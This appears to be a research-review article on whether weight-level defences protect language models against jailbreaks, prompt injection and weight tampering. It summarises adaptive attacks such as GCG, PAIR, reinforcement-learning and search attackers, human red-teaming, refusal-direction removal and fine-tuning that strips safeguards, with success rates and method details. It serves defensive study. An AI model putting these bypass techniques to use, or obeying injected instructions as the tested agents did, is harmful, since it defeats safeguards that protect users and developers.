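Anthropic reports the percentages, and the counts for the last three rows are calculated from them. Without auto mode, only about two attacks succeeded across the three Claude models, so auto mode could add very little in this test. Nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves, which makes the second row the one to compare with a weight-level defence. Anthropic doesn't describe a weight edit, so the resistance presumably comes from training. Codex's reviewer had a much larger effect than auto mode, stopping about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

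The test's strengths are that an outside company ran it, Anthropic couldn't tune its models to the scenarios, and both agents used the same browser tools. But Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among those tested. Every model in the table therefore faced attacks designed for a different model, much as Sophos's salted models faced jailbreaks that GCG had found on the originals. This may have affected the two companies' models differently. Attacks often transfer better between related models, which would make Claude's low rate more impressive. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models to resist whatever worked on Opus 4.7, an advantage that OpenAI's model wouldn't have had. Each scenario ran ten times, so the 720 attempts cover only 72 different attacks.

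Other tests in the same article show that auto mode's classifier misses some dangerous commands and attacks. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, it blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo had withheld some of the attacks from Anthropic, and the improved classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed.

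Willison called Anthropic's claims about prompt injection big and wrote that he "would love to believe" them. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that on 26 August, less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, a researcher reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four runs out of five.

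## Do defences in the weights survive adaptive attacks?

Most defences in the weights haven't survived adaptive attacks. Since 2024, outside researchers have attacked several that did well in their developers' own tests, and the attacks have usually succeeded more than half the time, sometimes every time. One recent defence has held up much better, but so far only its developers have reported attacking it. All of these results are for fine-tuned models. Only their own developers have run comparable tests on targeted edits.

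### Two early failures

The Center for AI Safety trained R2D2, a model with 7 billion weights, to resist GCG, the gradient-based search. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported that GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time against R2D2, compared with 88.7% against an ordinary chat model from the same family. The training helped much less against PAIR, the attack that keeps rewording a request, which succeeded 59.9% of the time against R2D2 and 69.5% against the ordinary model.

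In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) got R2D2 to comply with all 50 harmful requests they tried. The best earlier attack had reached 61%, though on a different set of requests. Their method was simpler than GCG. They noticed that R2D2 was unusually sensitive to examples in the prompt and wrote a prompt that exploited this. They then improved a short piece of added text by random trial and error, using up to 10,000 steps and ten restarts. This search needed the model's next-token probabilities but no gradients.

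Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences against prompt injection, mostly filters and prompts, on 100 cases from InjecAgent. For the one defence in the weights, they fine-tuned a small agent, built on Vicuna-7B, on examples of failed injections, which reduced the success rate of ordinary injections from 56% to 12%. They then ran GCG against the fine-tuned agent, with full access to its weights and prompts, and the rate rose above 50%. The other seven defences also ended up above 50%.

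The attack on the fine-tuned agent could probably have been stronger. The attack text targeted only the agent's first action, and many attempts to steal data failed at the second step, when the agent had to send the data somewhere.

### Circuit breakers

R2D2 was trained to resist a particular attack. Zou and colleagues wanted a defence that didn't depend on how the attack worked. Every jailbreak has to get the model to write something harmful, so they trained models to become incoherent when they start writing harmful text. They call the method circuit breaking.

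The training uses one set of harmful answers and another of ordinary conversations and refusals. For a model that already refuses well, the researchers removed the harmful requests from the first set and kept only the answers, because with the requests included the model might refuse and never enter the state they wanted to disrupt.

Let a be the original model's activations on a piece of text, and a′ the activations of the model in training. On harmful text, training minimises

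max(0, cos(a, a′))

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the original activations are (3, 4), new activations of (4, 3) give a cosine of 0.96, while (4, −3) gives 0. The penalty stops once the cosine reaches 0, because the aim is only to make the new activations unrelated to the old ones. On harmless text, the penalty is the distance between a and a′, which keeps the model's ordinary behaviour mostly unchanged. Training starts with all the emphasis on the first penalty and ends with equal emphasis on both.

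A model trained with circuit breaking often breaks off or produces gibberish partway into a harmful answer. Like Orgad and colleagues' edit, which sets a small number of weights to zero, circuit breaking weakens the model's ability to write harmful answers instead of strengthening its refusals. But its weight changes come from training, so it is a form of fine-tuning.

In the original evaluation, the defence cut the average attack success rate against Llama 3 8B from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten tests, one of which used plain requests. The rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5% for GCG, and from 84.9% to 3.3% for attacks that write the beginning of the model's reply. The model's score on a conversation test barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. Cygnet, a more elaborate version of the defence that adds other controls on the model's activations, had an average attack success rate of 0.8%.

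Zou and colleagues also tried an attack that changes the input's embeddings directly, which gives an attacker far more freedom than choosing words. It succeeded 9.6% of the time against Llama and 15.7% against Mistral. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, thought these rates were suspiciously low, because attacks with that much freedom nearly always succeed on other kinds of neural network. They changed the optimiser and the starting point, and the rates rose to 51.7% and 57.2%. They then collected 20 responses during each attack and counted the attack as successful if any response was harmful, which brought both rates to 100%.

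The last step partly reflects a more generous way of counting, but an attacker who can read 20 responses needs only one to be harmful. The attack shows that the original test was too weak to support its result. It doesn't show that circuit breakers made anything worse, since it also reached 100% on ordinary models. The attacker needs access to the weights, which Schwinn and Geisler call unrealistic for a closed model.

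Attackers without the weights soon did well too. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired people experienced in attacking language models and gave them only a chat window. Up to three people tried each harmful request, with up to 30 minutes each. They succeeded on 51.7% of 240 requests against the circuit-breaker version of Llama, while six automated single-message attacks together succeeded on 8.3%. People succeeded even more often against Cygnet, at 70.4%, although no automated attack of this kind had beaten it in its developers' tests.

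Li and colleagues didn't have people attack an undefended Llama, so their figures can't show how much the circuit breakers helped. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Llama with and without circuit breakers, using another language model as the attacker in conversations of up to ten turns. The attacker succeeded 54.2% of the time against the circuit-breaker model and only slightly more often against the original. The test covered just ten harmful goals, with 20 attempts at each, but it suggests that circuit breakers did little against attacks that build up gradually.

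A defence can look strong against an attack that wasn't designed for it. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) took a model trained to write GCG-style text against the original Llama 2 7B and used it to attack a circuit-breaker version. With 200 tries per request, it succeeded on 10 of 520 requests in one set and none of 100 in another. A year later, Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker directly against circuit breakers and reached a 100% success rate.

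### Twelve defences and four ways of attacking

That result comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, the most thorough outside test of published defences so far. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released it in October 2025, and it later appeared at USENIX Security 2026. Of the twelve defences, three rely on prompts, three on training, four on filters, and two on a secret the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

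All their attacks repeat the same cycle of proposing some text, scoring how well it works, keeping the best attempts and revising them. They ran this cycle in four ways:

- **Gradients.** The researchers consider gradient attacks unreliable for language models and ran GCG against only one defence, which was based on prompts.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model with no safety training writes an attack, sees the reply and a score, and tries again, five times per session. It gets 32 sessions for each request, and training adjusts its weights as it goes. It also receives the section of the defence's own paper that explains how the defence works.
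- **Search.** Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, while another model rates from 1 to 10 how close each one came. The search stops after 800 queries.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes by planting instructions in material that an agent would read. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but didn't know which defence it had, if any.

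The researchers chose whichever attack they expected to work best on each defence and mostly kept to the defence's original benchmark. The success rates therefore can't rank the defences against each other. For the three in the weights, the main results were:

| Defence | Task | Attack | What the attacker saw | Tries allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Harmful requests | Reinforcement learning | Replies and token probabilities | 160 per request | 100% |
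| StruQ | Text tasks with planted instructions | Reinforcement learning | Replies and token probabilities | 160 per task | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | AgentDojo | Search | The agent's replies and actions | 800 per task | 96% |

Meta SecAlign's developers originally reported an attack success rate of about 2% on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with a fixed attack on their own selection of 80 cases, so the higher rate under adaptive attack comes from the adaptive search rather than their set-up. They conclude that the defence offers "essentially no protection" against an attacker who adapts.

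For StruQ, an earlier defence against injection, the attacker had to make the model print a set phrase. The attacker model sometimes scored highly without exposing a real weakness, for example by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so these tricks shouldn't have inflated the results.

People did better than the automated search. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attacked, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each combination and the search ran only once. But the best individual who tried all 29 still succeeded on 75%. A defence that survives automated attacks may therefore still fail against a determined person.

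### Retests in 2026

Meta SecAlign is a convenient target because its weights are public, and most outside tests since then have attacked it. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) introduced the trained attacker that Peng and colleagues later ran against SecOPD. Nearly all of the attacker's early attempts against Meta SecAlign failed, and ordinary reinforcement learning stopped exploring before it found anything useful. *PISmith* changed the training so that the attacker kept its attempts varied and learned more from its rare successes. The attacker then succeeded against the 8-billion-weight version of Meta SecAlign 87% of the time on its first try and 100% of the time within ten tries.

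*Claudini* (2026) used AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, to repeatedly rewrite GCG-style search algorithms, test them and build on the best. The strongest algorithm succeeded on all 50 test tasks against Meta SecAlign 70B, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after tuning. The agents had developed it on other models, for the unrelated task of forcing a model to print random tokens. The attack needs the weights, and its goal was only to make the model print one word. Still, Meta SecAlign's developers had measured a 47.3% success rate with ordinary GCG on a different set of text tasks, and that lower rate may reflect the weakness of GCG as much as the strength of the defence.

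Two other retests are harder to interpret. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* averaged the highest attack success rates against several defences. For agents built on Qwen3 4B, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did well against fixed attacks, a group that includes Meta SecAlign. However, the adaptive attacks ran only on the 40 deliberately vulnerable cases, while the fixed ones ran on 420, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases. The paper's own defence kept the success rate of each of the six adaptive attacks below 10%, or at most three successes out of 40.

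The other retest suggests that a training recipe may not carry over to a new model, even against fixed attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) applied SecAlign's method to Qwen3 8B and reduced the success rate of these attacks only from 63.6% to 56.5% on one benchmark and from 72.0% to 49.9% on another. The researchers used their own training data and were comparing the method with their own defence, so they may not have got the best results from it.

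Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *SecPO*. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks break Meta SecAlign, an earlier defence that Chen also worked on, more than 95% of the time. They attribute this to Meta SecAlign's training, which used only weak, simulated injections and a formula that ties the model to the behaviour of the undefended original.

In Meta SecAlign's formula, both the model in training and the original see the injection, so the original's tendency to obey it becomes the standard for comparison. In SecPO, the original model sees the clean input instead. The penalty becomes

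−log σ(β [log (p(g | injected) / q(g | clean)) − log (p(b | injected) / q(b | clean))])

where p is the probability from the model in training, q the probability from the original model, g the good answer and b the bad one.

Suppose an injection lowers the original model's probability of giving the good answer from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises its probability of giving the bad answer from 0.001 to 0.5. Meta SecAlign's penalty still starts at 0.69, as it does for every injection. SecPO's ratios start at 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 for the good answer and 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500 for the bad one. With β at 0.1, these ratios give a penalty of about 1.16 and a push on the weights about 37% stronger than Meta SecAlign's. SecPO therefore concentrates training on the injections that work, and one that had no effect on the original model would get no extra push.

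Chen and colleagues combine this with much stronger training attacks. They repeatedly attack the latest version of the model with PAIR, keep the strongest injection from 240 tries, and train the model on it. Nasr and colleagues had pointed out that image classifiers became meaningfully resistant only when trained on attacks optimised during training.

The researchers then ran the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* against the finished model, which is based on Qwen3.6-27B. With 800 attempts per AgentDojo task, the attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta SecAlign. Across three adaptive attacks, the highest success rate was 13.3% against the new model and 94.0% against Meta SecAlign. The model showed no noticeable loss of ability on nine benchmarks. Earlier adaptive attacks on SecOPD covered only text tasks, so the agent result is new.

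In both PAIR and the search attack, a language model keeps refining its attempts, so the defended model had trained on something similar to its main test. One of the three attacks used reinforcement learning instead, which makes the result more convincing. The test also covers only attackers who don't have the weights. Meta SecAlign also looked strong until other people attacked it, and others can now look for more effective attacks on this model because Chen and colleagues have released it.

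No outside group appears to have published an adaptive attack on a targeted edit, whether ROSI, Circuit-Based Safety Editing or one of Hirundo's commercial edits. The best evidence comes from the GCG attacks that Chu and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues each ran against their own edited models. Circuit breakers are the closest precedent for Orgad and colleagues' edit. They also withstood GCG in their developers' tests, but later failed about half the time when people attacked the model through extended conversation.

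### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

A defence that attackers can eventually beat may still deter most of them. Nasr and colleagues chose not to study this. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, and they argue that a defence isn't secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it within a day. They accept that filters can be useful because they stop unsophisticated attacks. The same could be true of a weight-level defence.

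Their results show roughly how much harder Meta SecAlign was to attack. They ran the search against Meta SecAlign and Llama 3.3 70B, the model it is built on, each alone and with various outside defences. The table gives the share of tasks on which the search succeeded and, for those tasks, the median number of queries before the first success.

| Outside defence | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
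|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 14 queries | 96%, 37 queries |
| Reminder of the user's task | 100%, 17 queries | 99%, 37 queries |
| Model Armor (filter) | 82%, 22 queries | 82%, 70 queries |
| PIGuard (filter) | 61%, 45 queries | 64%, 93 queries |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 95%, 13 queries | 84%, 77 queries |

Meta SecAlign made the search take between two and six times as many queries but hardly changed how often it eventually succeeded, except when combined with MELON. A program can make 37 attempts very quickly, so the extra queries are a small obstacle. They would matter more if every failed attempt carried a risk, for example if the service suspended accounts that kept sending attacks.

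The attacker may also be able to prepare most of the attack in advance. Yin and colleagues trained their attack model on 100 examples from a single question-answering dataset, then used it on 13 benchmarks, including long documents and search results. Such a model needs to be trained only once, however many victims it is used on. If the victim's weights are public, the attacker can practise entirely on their own computer, where no one can see the failed attempts or limit their number.

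Other defences have increased the attacker's work by more. Against SecPO, attacks failed on more than nine tasks in ten, even with 800 attempts per task. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) broke one jailbreak detector and proposed a replacement. The strongest attack on the replacement succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing. Both detectors read a model's activations without changing its weights, so this result isn't evidence for a weight-level defence. Weight-level defences would be easier to judge if more tests reported how many attempts or how much computing an attack needs alongside its success rate, but few tests of any defence do.

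Human attackers mostly need time. Successful jailbreaks took Li and colleagues' testers an average of 13.9 minutes on the circuit-breaker model and 16.5 on Cygnet. That might discourage a curious person, but someone who badly wants one dangerous answer can spend days on it. The testers had 240 different requests to get through, with half an hour each.

A second argument for these methods is that laboratory attackers have more access than real ones. This is a good objection to some results. Schwinn and Geisler, Zhan and colleagues and *Claudini* used the model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. The reinforcement learning attacks on circuit breakers and StruQ used token probabilities, which many services don't provide. But the people who broke circuit breakers worked only through a chat window, and two of the attacks that defeated Meta SecAlign used only what the model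 wrote or did.

Even those two attacks require information that some real attackers lack. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page may never see how an agent responded to it, and may not know what the user asked for. Chen and colleagues let their attacker know the user's request and the surrounding data, and acknowledge that this favours the attacker. An attack tuned to one request might fail on another, so a 96% success rate in the laboratory doesn't mean that 96% of planted instructions would work on other people's agents.

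Newer models may do better than the ones in these tests. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack without any outside defence. The search succeeded against it on 75% of tasks, with a median of 58 queries, compared with a 96% success rate against Meta SecAlign. The researchers expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. Chen and colleagues report that the later GPT-5.5 is about as hard to attack as their own model when both face 800 attempts. They attribute GPT-5.5's resistance partly to several proprietary defences, some of which may be outside the weights.

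Attacks are improving too. In *Claudini*, agents started from published attack methods and found their best algorithm within about a hundred experiments, with no further human ideas. They progressed mostly by recombining and tuning those methods. Defenders who rely on attacks being hard to develop therefore have to allow for agents that can do much of an attack researcher's work.

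## What if the attacker can change the weights too?

Jailbreaks and prompt injections change only a model's input, even if the attacker used a copy of the weights to design them. But anyone who downloads an edited open-weight model, such as Hirundo's version of Gemma, can also edit its weights again, which researchers call tampering, and perhaps undo the protection.

### Who faces tampering

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers faces this threat only if someone steals them or, in a limited form, if it lets customers fine-tune the model. It can also filter the model's inputs and outputs. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because people run the model on their own computers and can switch off any filter.

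Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse can download one instead of tampering with a model themselves. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites an audit that found more than 8,600 open-weight models with altered safety behaviour on public sites, with tens of millions of downloads.

Users may want to remove a defence against jailbreaks because it restrains them. They have little reason to remove a defence against prompt injection, which protects them, but they might do so by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts accidental damage as a form of tampering, because fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its safeguards. A company that fine-tunes an edited model on its own customer emails should retest the model's resistance to injection afterwards.

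### How few neurons a refusal can depend on

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2026 that 50 of the 350,208 neurons in Qwen3-4B control the model's refusal template. It found them with perturbation probing, which runs a model twice per prompt to estimate how much each neuron contributes to a behaviour. Switching off the 50 neurons changed the type of response on 80% of 520 harmful prompts.

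The model still gave very little harmful help. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026), the full paper behind Unit 42's announcement, reports that 57% of the responses changed from a stock refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or dangerous. Only three of the 520 complied, and all three included disclaimers. The researchers conclude that the neurons determine how the model refuses, not whether it does, and that more robust safety behaviour lies underneath.

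Unit 42's announcement leaves out the three-in-520 result and is bleaker than the paper, saying that refusal "lives in a thin template layer" that an attacker could disable. It recommends adding external filters, which Palo Alto Networks sells. That may be sensible, but the paper doesn't show that removing 50 neurons makes Qwen3-4B broadly helpful to criminals.

A smaller test in the paper does point that way. The researchers counted 12 of 14 refusals as turning into compliance, but they generated only 60 tokens of each reply, which may be too few to distinguish an answer from a long warning. The paper also doesn't reconcile this count with the larger test.

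The concentration also varies between models. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly each model favours words that begin a refusal over words that begin an answer. Switching off 50 neurons reduced this preference by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but had no effect on the Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 models they tested. Unit 42 suggests that a related measurement, which explained 81% of the variation across 13 models, could serve as a safety fragility score.

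Such a score could give false comfort, because refusal can be hard to remove by switching off neurons but easy to remove another way. Gemma 2 9B was one of the models that showed no effect, yet a standard attack on the refusal direction succeeded against it 66.5% of the time in tests by Muhamed and colleagues.

A defence can also have a small weak point even if it changed many weights. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after the training that taught it to follow instructions and refuse. All the changes large enough to register were in the attention weights, and none were in the neurons their method had identified. The training seems to have redirected information through neurons that were already there. We therefore can't infer how many weights an attacker would have to change from how many the defence changed.

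### Hiding refusal behind a decoy

Attacks that remove refusal without training usually start by measuring the refusal direction, much as ROSI does to strengthen it. Two defences from September 2026 change the weights to spoil that measurement.

Muhamed and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, call theirs Decoy Direction Optimization. In its simplest form, it rewrites one little-used neuron in each of several layers, nine of them in Llama 3 8B. Let a be how far the activations entering the neuron lie along the refusal direction. The neuron then adds

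s β a² σ(βa) u

to the token's list of numbers. Here u is a decoy direction at right angles to the refusal direction, s and β set the strength, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the values used for Llama 3 (s = 0.46 and β = 1.3), the neuron adds about 9.5 units of decoy when a is 4, about 0.5 when a is 1, and only 0.05 when a is −4. Harmful prompts get much more of the decoy than harmless ones, so an attacker who compares the two mostly measures the decoy.

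The researchers prove a limit on how much of the attacker's measured direction can overlap with refusal. For an attacker who removes a single direction, it is

overlap ≤ r ÷ (D − m)

where D is the strength of the decoy in the measurement, m is the strength of everything else, and r is the part of m that comes from refusal. An overlap of 1 means that the attacker has found a direction that lies wholly within refusal, and 0 means that the attacker has missed it completely. If D is 50, m is 10 and r is 4, the overlap is at most 0.1. The proof assumes that the decoy is exactly at right angles to refusal and covers only one measurement. It also limits an angle, which doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing.

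The choice of decoy matters a lot. Random decoys lowered the success rate of the standard attack on Llama 3 only from 85.1% to 72.3%, so the researchers choose them with an optimiser while keeping the rest of the model unchanged. One run takes about two minutes on a single GPU. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B in per cent.

| Removal attack | Undefended | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
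| Standard attack | 85.1 | 1.8 |
| Automated public tool, best of 200 trials | 88.7 | 18.0 |
| Attacker who knows of the decoys, best of eight rounds | 73 | 65 |

For the last row, Muhamed and colleagues used a version with more varied decoys, designed for this kind of attacker, and a single judge instead of three. The defence lowered the highest success rate by only eight percentage points, to 65%. Another version, with different settings, reached 75%, slightly worse than no defence at all. The researchers compare their 65% with 58% for the best defence that relies on training, which is a good result for a method that needs much less computation. But compared with the undefended model, neither defence achieves much once the attacker adapts.

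The decoys did make the attack more damaging to the model. On a ten-point test of conversation, the undefended model lost about 0.4 points when the attack was most successful, while the defended one lost 1.5. That loss might deter someone who wants a good chatbot with no restrictions. The attack is unlikely to deter them by taking too long, since all eight rounds take 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU.

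One of the trained defences did better against the automated tool, which succeeded 1.3% of the time. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training spreads refusal over more weights, which makes it harder to edit out. But training alone isn't enough, because the tool succeeded more than 80% of the time against two other trained defences.

The decoys also made ordinary jailbreaks less effective. GCG's success rate fell from 27.7% to 1.7%, but PAIR, which rewords requests, still succeeded 37.5% of the time, down from 55.1%. With the decoys, the model fully answered 91.6% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, down from 94.8%. A further edit raised this to 99.2%.

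These tests assume that the attacker can't get the unedited model. The original Llama 3 is already public, so anyone who wants to avoid the decoys can download that instead. The method could be useful to a developer who applies it before releasing a new model. Muhamed and colleagues also propose that sites hosting models could apply it, but that would help only if no unprotected copy is easy to find elsewhere.

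### Corrupting the measurement and repairing it

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) has a similar aim but works on pairs of neighbouring layers. It trains a small addition to the first layer's weights, called the bait, that makes that layer's activations for harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart. A second addition, in the next layer, repairs the activations so that the model still behaves normally. An attacker who measures the refusal direction after the first layer gets a corrupted estimate.

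The developers tested four models with the same automated tool that Muhamed and colleagues used. The tool tried 200 edits in each search, and the developers recorded the lowest number of refusals on 100 harmful prompts among edits that kept the model's behaviour on harmless prompts within a set distance of the original. The table shows refusals without and with the defence, under a strict distance limit of 0.10 and a loose limit of 1.0.

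| Model | Strict limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 46 → 78 | 5 → 60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 → 60 | 8 → 33 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5 → 67 | 2 → 64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 → 82 | 0 → 59 |
| Average | 16.25 → 71.75 | 3.75 → 54 |

The defence helped every model under both limits, but an attacker who accepted more change to the model could still suppress refusals on nearly half the prompts on average. Under a stricter limit of 0.05, the defence made Qwen3 4B easier to attack, cutting its refusals from 97 to 78. General knowledge scores hardly changed, but Gemma 3 1B's score for following precise instructions fell from 57.3% to 53.4%.

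These figures aren't comparable with the 18% for Decoy Direction Optimization because *Bait-and-Recover* counts refusals, whereas Muhamed and colleagues used judges to decide whether a reply was harmful. A garbled reply could count as a successful attack under the first measure but not the second.

More importantly, *Bait-and-Recover* tested only one family of edit searches, with the tool's usual way of measuring the refusal direction. The paper acknowledges that other ways of measuring it might work better, and it doesn't compare its method directly with earlier defences. The tool searches for the best edit to each model but doesn't account for the bait. Decoy Direction Optimization also looked strong until its developers tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked, and *Bait-and-Recover* has had no equivalent test.

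### Fine-tuning the protection away

Neither paper claims that its defence withstands fine-tuning. Muhamed and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from their tests because they want to stop the easiest and most common attacks. *Bait-and-Recover* says that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo safety training. Thirty such examples undid most of Orgad and colleagues' edit.

Defences built specifically to resist fine-tuning haven't lasted long either. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) review earlier research and write that attackers can consistently undo existing methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps (single adjustments of the weights) or fewer. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences last several hundred in outside tests.

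Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, one of which used circuit breakers. They used nine kinds of tampering, most of which involved fine-tuning, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered a harmful request, and excluded any attack that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by more than a tenth. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74.

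That result is for the most successful of the nine attacks, so a defence might have resisted some of the others. But an attacker with the weights can try several methods and keep whichever works. Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't guarantee resistance to simpler attacks either. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that attacks without fine-tuning raised success rates against two defences against fine-tuning from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

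Fine-tuning can accidentally remove a defence just as effectively as deliberate tampering. When O’Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breakers meant to block knowledge related to biological weapons quickly stopped working.

O'Brien and colleagues had much more success by removing documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data, then training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times as much as the defences added after training could withstand. The filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities and took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

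The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and an attack that combined this with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't repair a finished model. And filtering would be hard to use against prompt injection, because injections exploit the ability to follow instructions, which a useful model has to learn.

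## Why do fixed attack suites overstate robustness?

Most of the low attack success rates reported for weight-level defences come from fixed attack suites. The rates usually rise when attackers adapt, and they rose above 90% for most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. This gap has several causes, and the published data often contain signs of which ones apply.

### The average attack and the best one

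A fixed suite's attack success rate is the share of its prompts that work. If 5 of 100 prompts work, the rate is 5%, and adding 100 prompts that fail would halve it without making the model any safer. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, and can write new ones after seeing how the model responds.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much adapting helps an attacker. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a model did a job, such as reviewing code or answering support tickets, while an attacker controlled part of what it read. A second model played the attacker. It wrote an attack, saw the reply and the score, and tried again, up to 15 times. The defending model started afresh each time. Three models played both roles, making nine pairings, and each pairing ran five times per scenario, for a total of 945 runs. The table shows the percentage of runs in which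 at least one attack succeeded.

| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

A test that scored only the first attempt would have found these models almost invulnerable. The rates were still rising at the fifteenth. (In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Jain and colleagues gave slightly different figures for 15 attempts, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

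The attacker wrote each first attempt for the scenario, so the first row only approximates what a suite of old prompts would measure. The researchers also revised their scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which probably makes the rise steeper than it would be elsewhere. But a control experiment on three scenarios shows that the attacker gained from more than repetition. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while attackers without that record also had 15 attempts and never succeeded.

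An average failure rate can also hide a serious weakness, which an attacker who can choose what to attack will target. Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall failure rate, but it failed to keep a previous user's password secret in 9 of 15 runs of one scenario and in 38 of 60 runs of a larger follow-up. Gemini accepted forged review scores for a rejected conference paper in 47 of 60 runs, while Opus never did.

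A defence can lower the average attack success rate and still leave a weak spot untouched. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt telling the model to distrust later text that contradicted earlier text. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270, but in the password scenario they stayed at 18 out of 45. A weight edit could have equally uneven effects to this prompt change, and only results broken down by type of attack would show them.

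Even an adaptive test finds only the attacks its attacker can produce. With Opus as the attacker, 16.8% of runs succeeded, compared with 5.4% for GPT-5.4. The three attackers together found about twice as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, though with three times as many runs. Human attackers add more variety. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, 2026).

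The same pattern appears in newer models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed, and most successes came from attacks that revised themselves after each failure. An earlier version of the study, *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), found that the strongest of these attacks broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of requests.

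### What repetition adds

If each of n independent tries succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Google DeepMind published a 4.78% attack success rate for Hirundo's edited Gemma. At that rate, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 62% of the time, and at least one of 50 would succeed about 91% of the time.

In the opposite case, 4.78% of attacks always work and the rest never do. Retrying a failed attack gains nothing, so someone who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 50 times still has a 4.78% chance of success. But an attacker can switch prompts. If 12 prompts in a list of 251 always work (4.78%), someone who tries 20 different ones at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of them, slightly better than in the independent case. The attacker can then reuse that prompt with success every time.

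Real models seem to fall between these cases. The table compares two calculations with Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. All figures are percentages.

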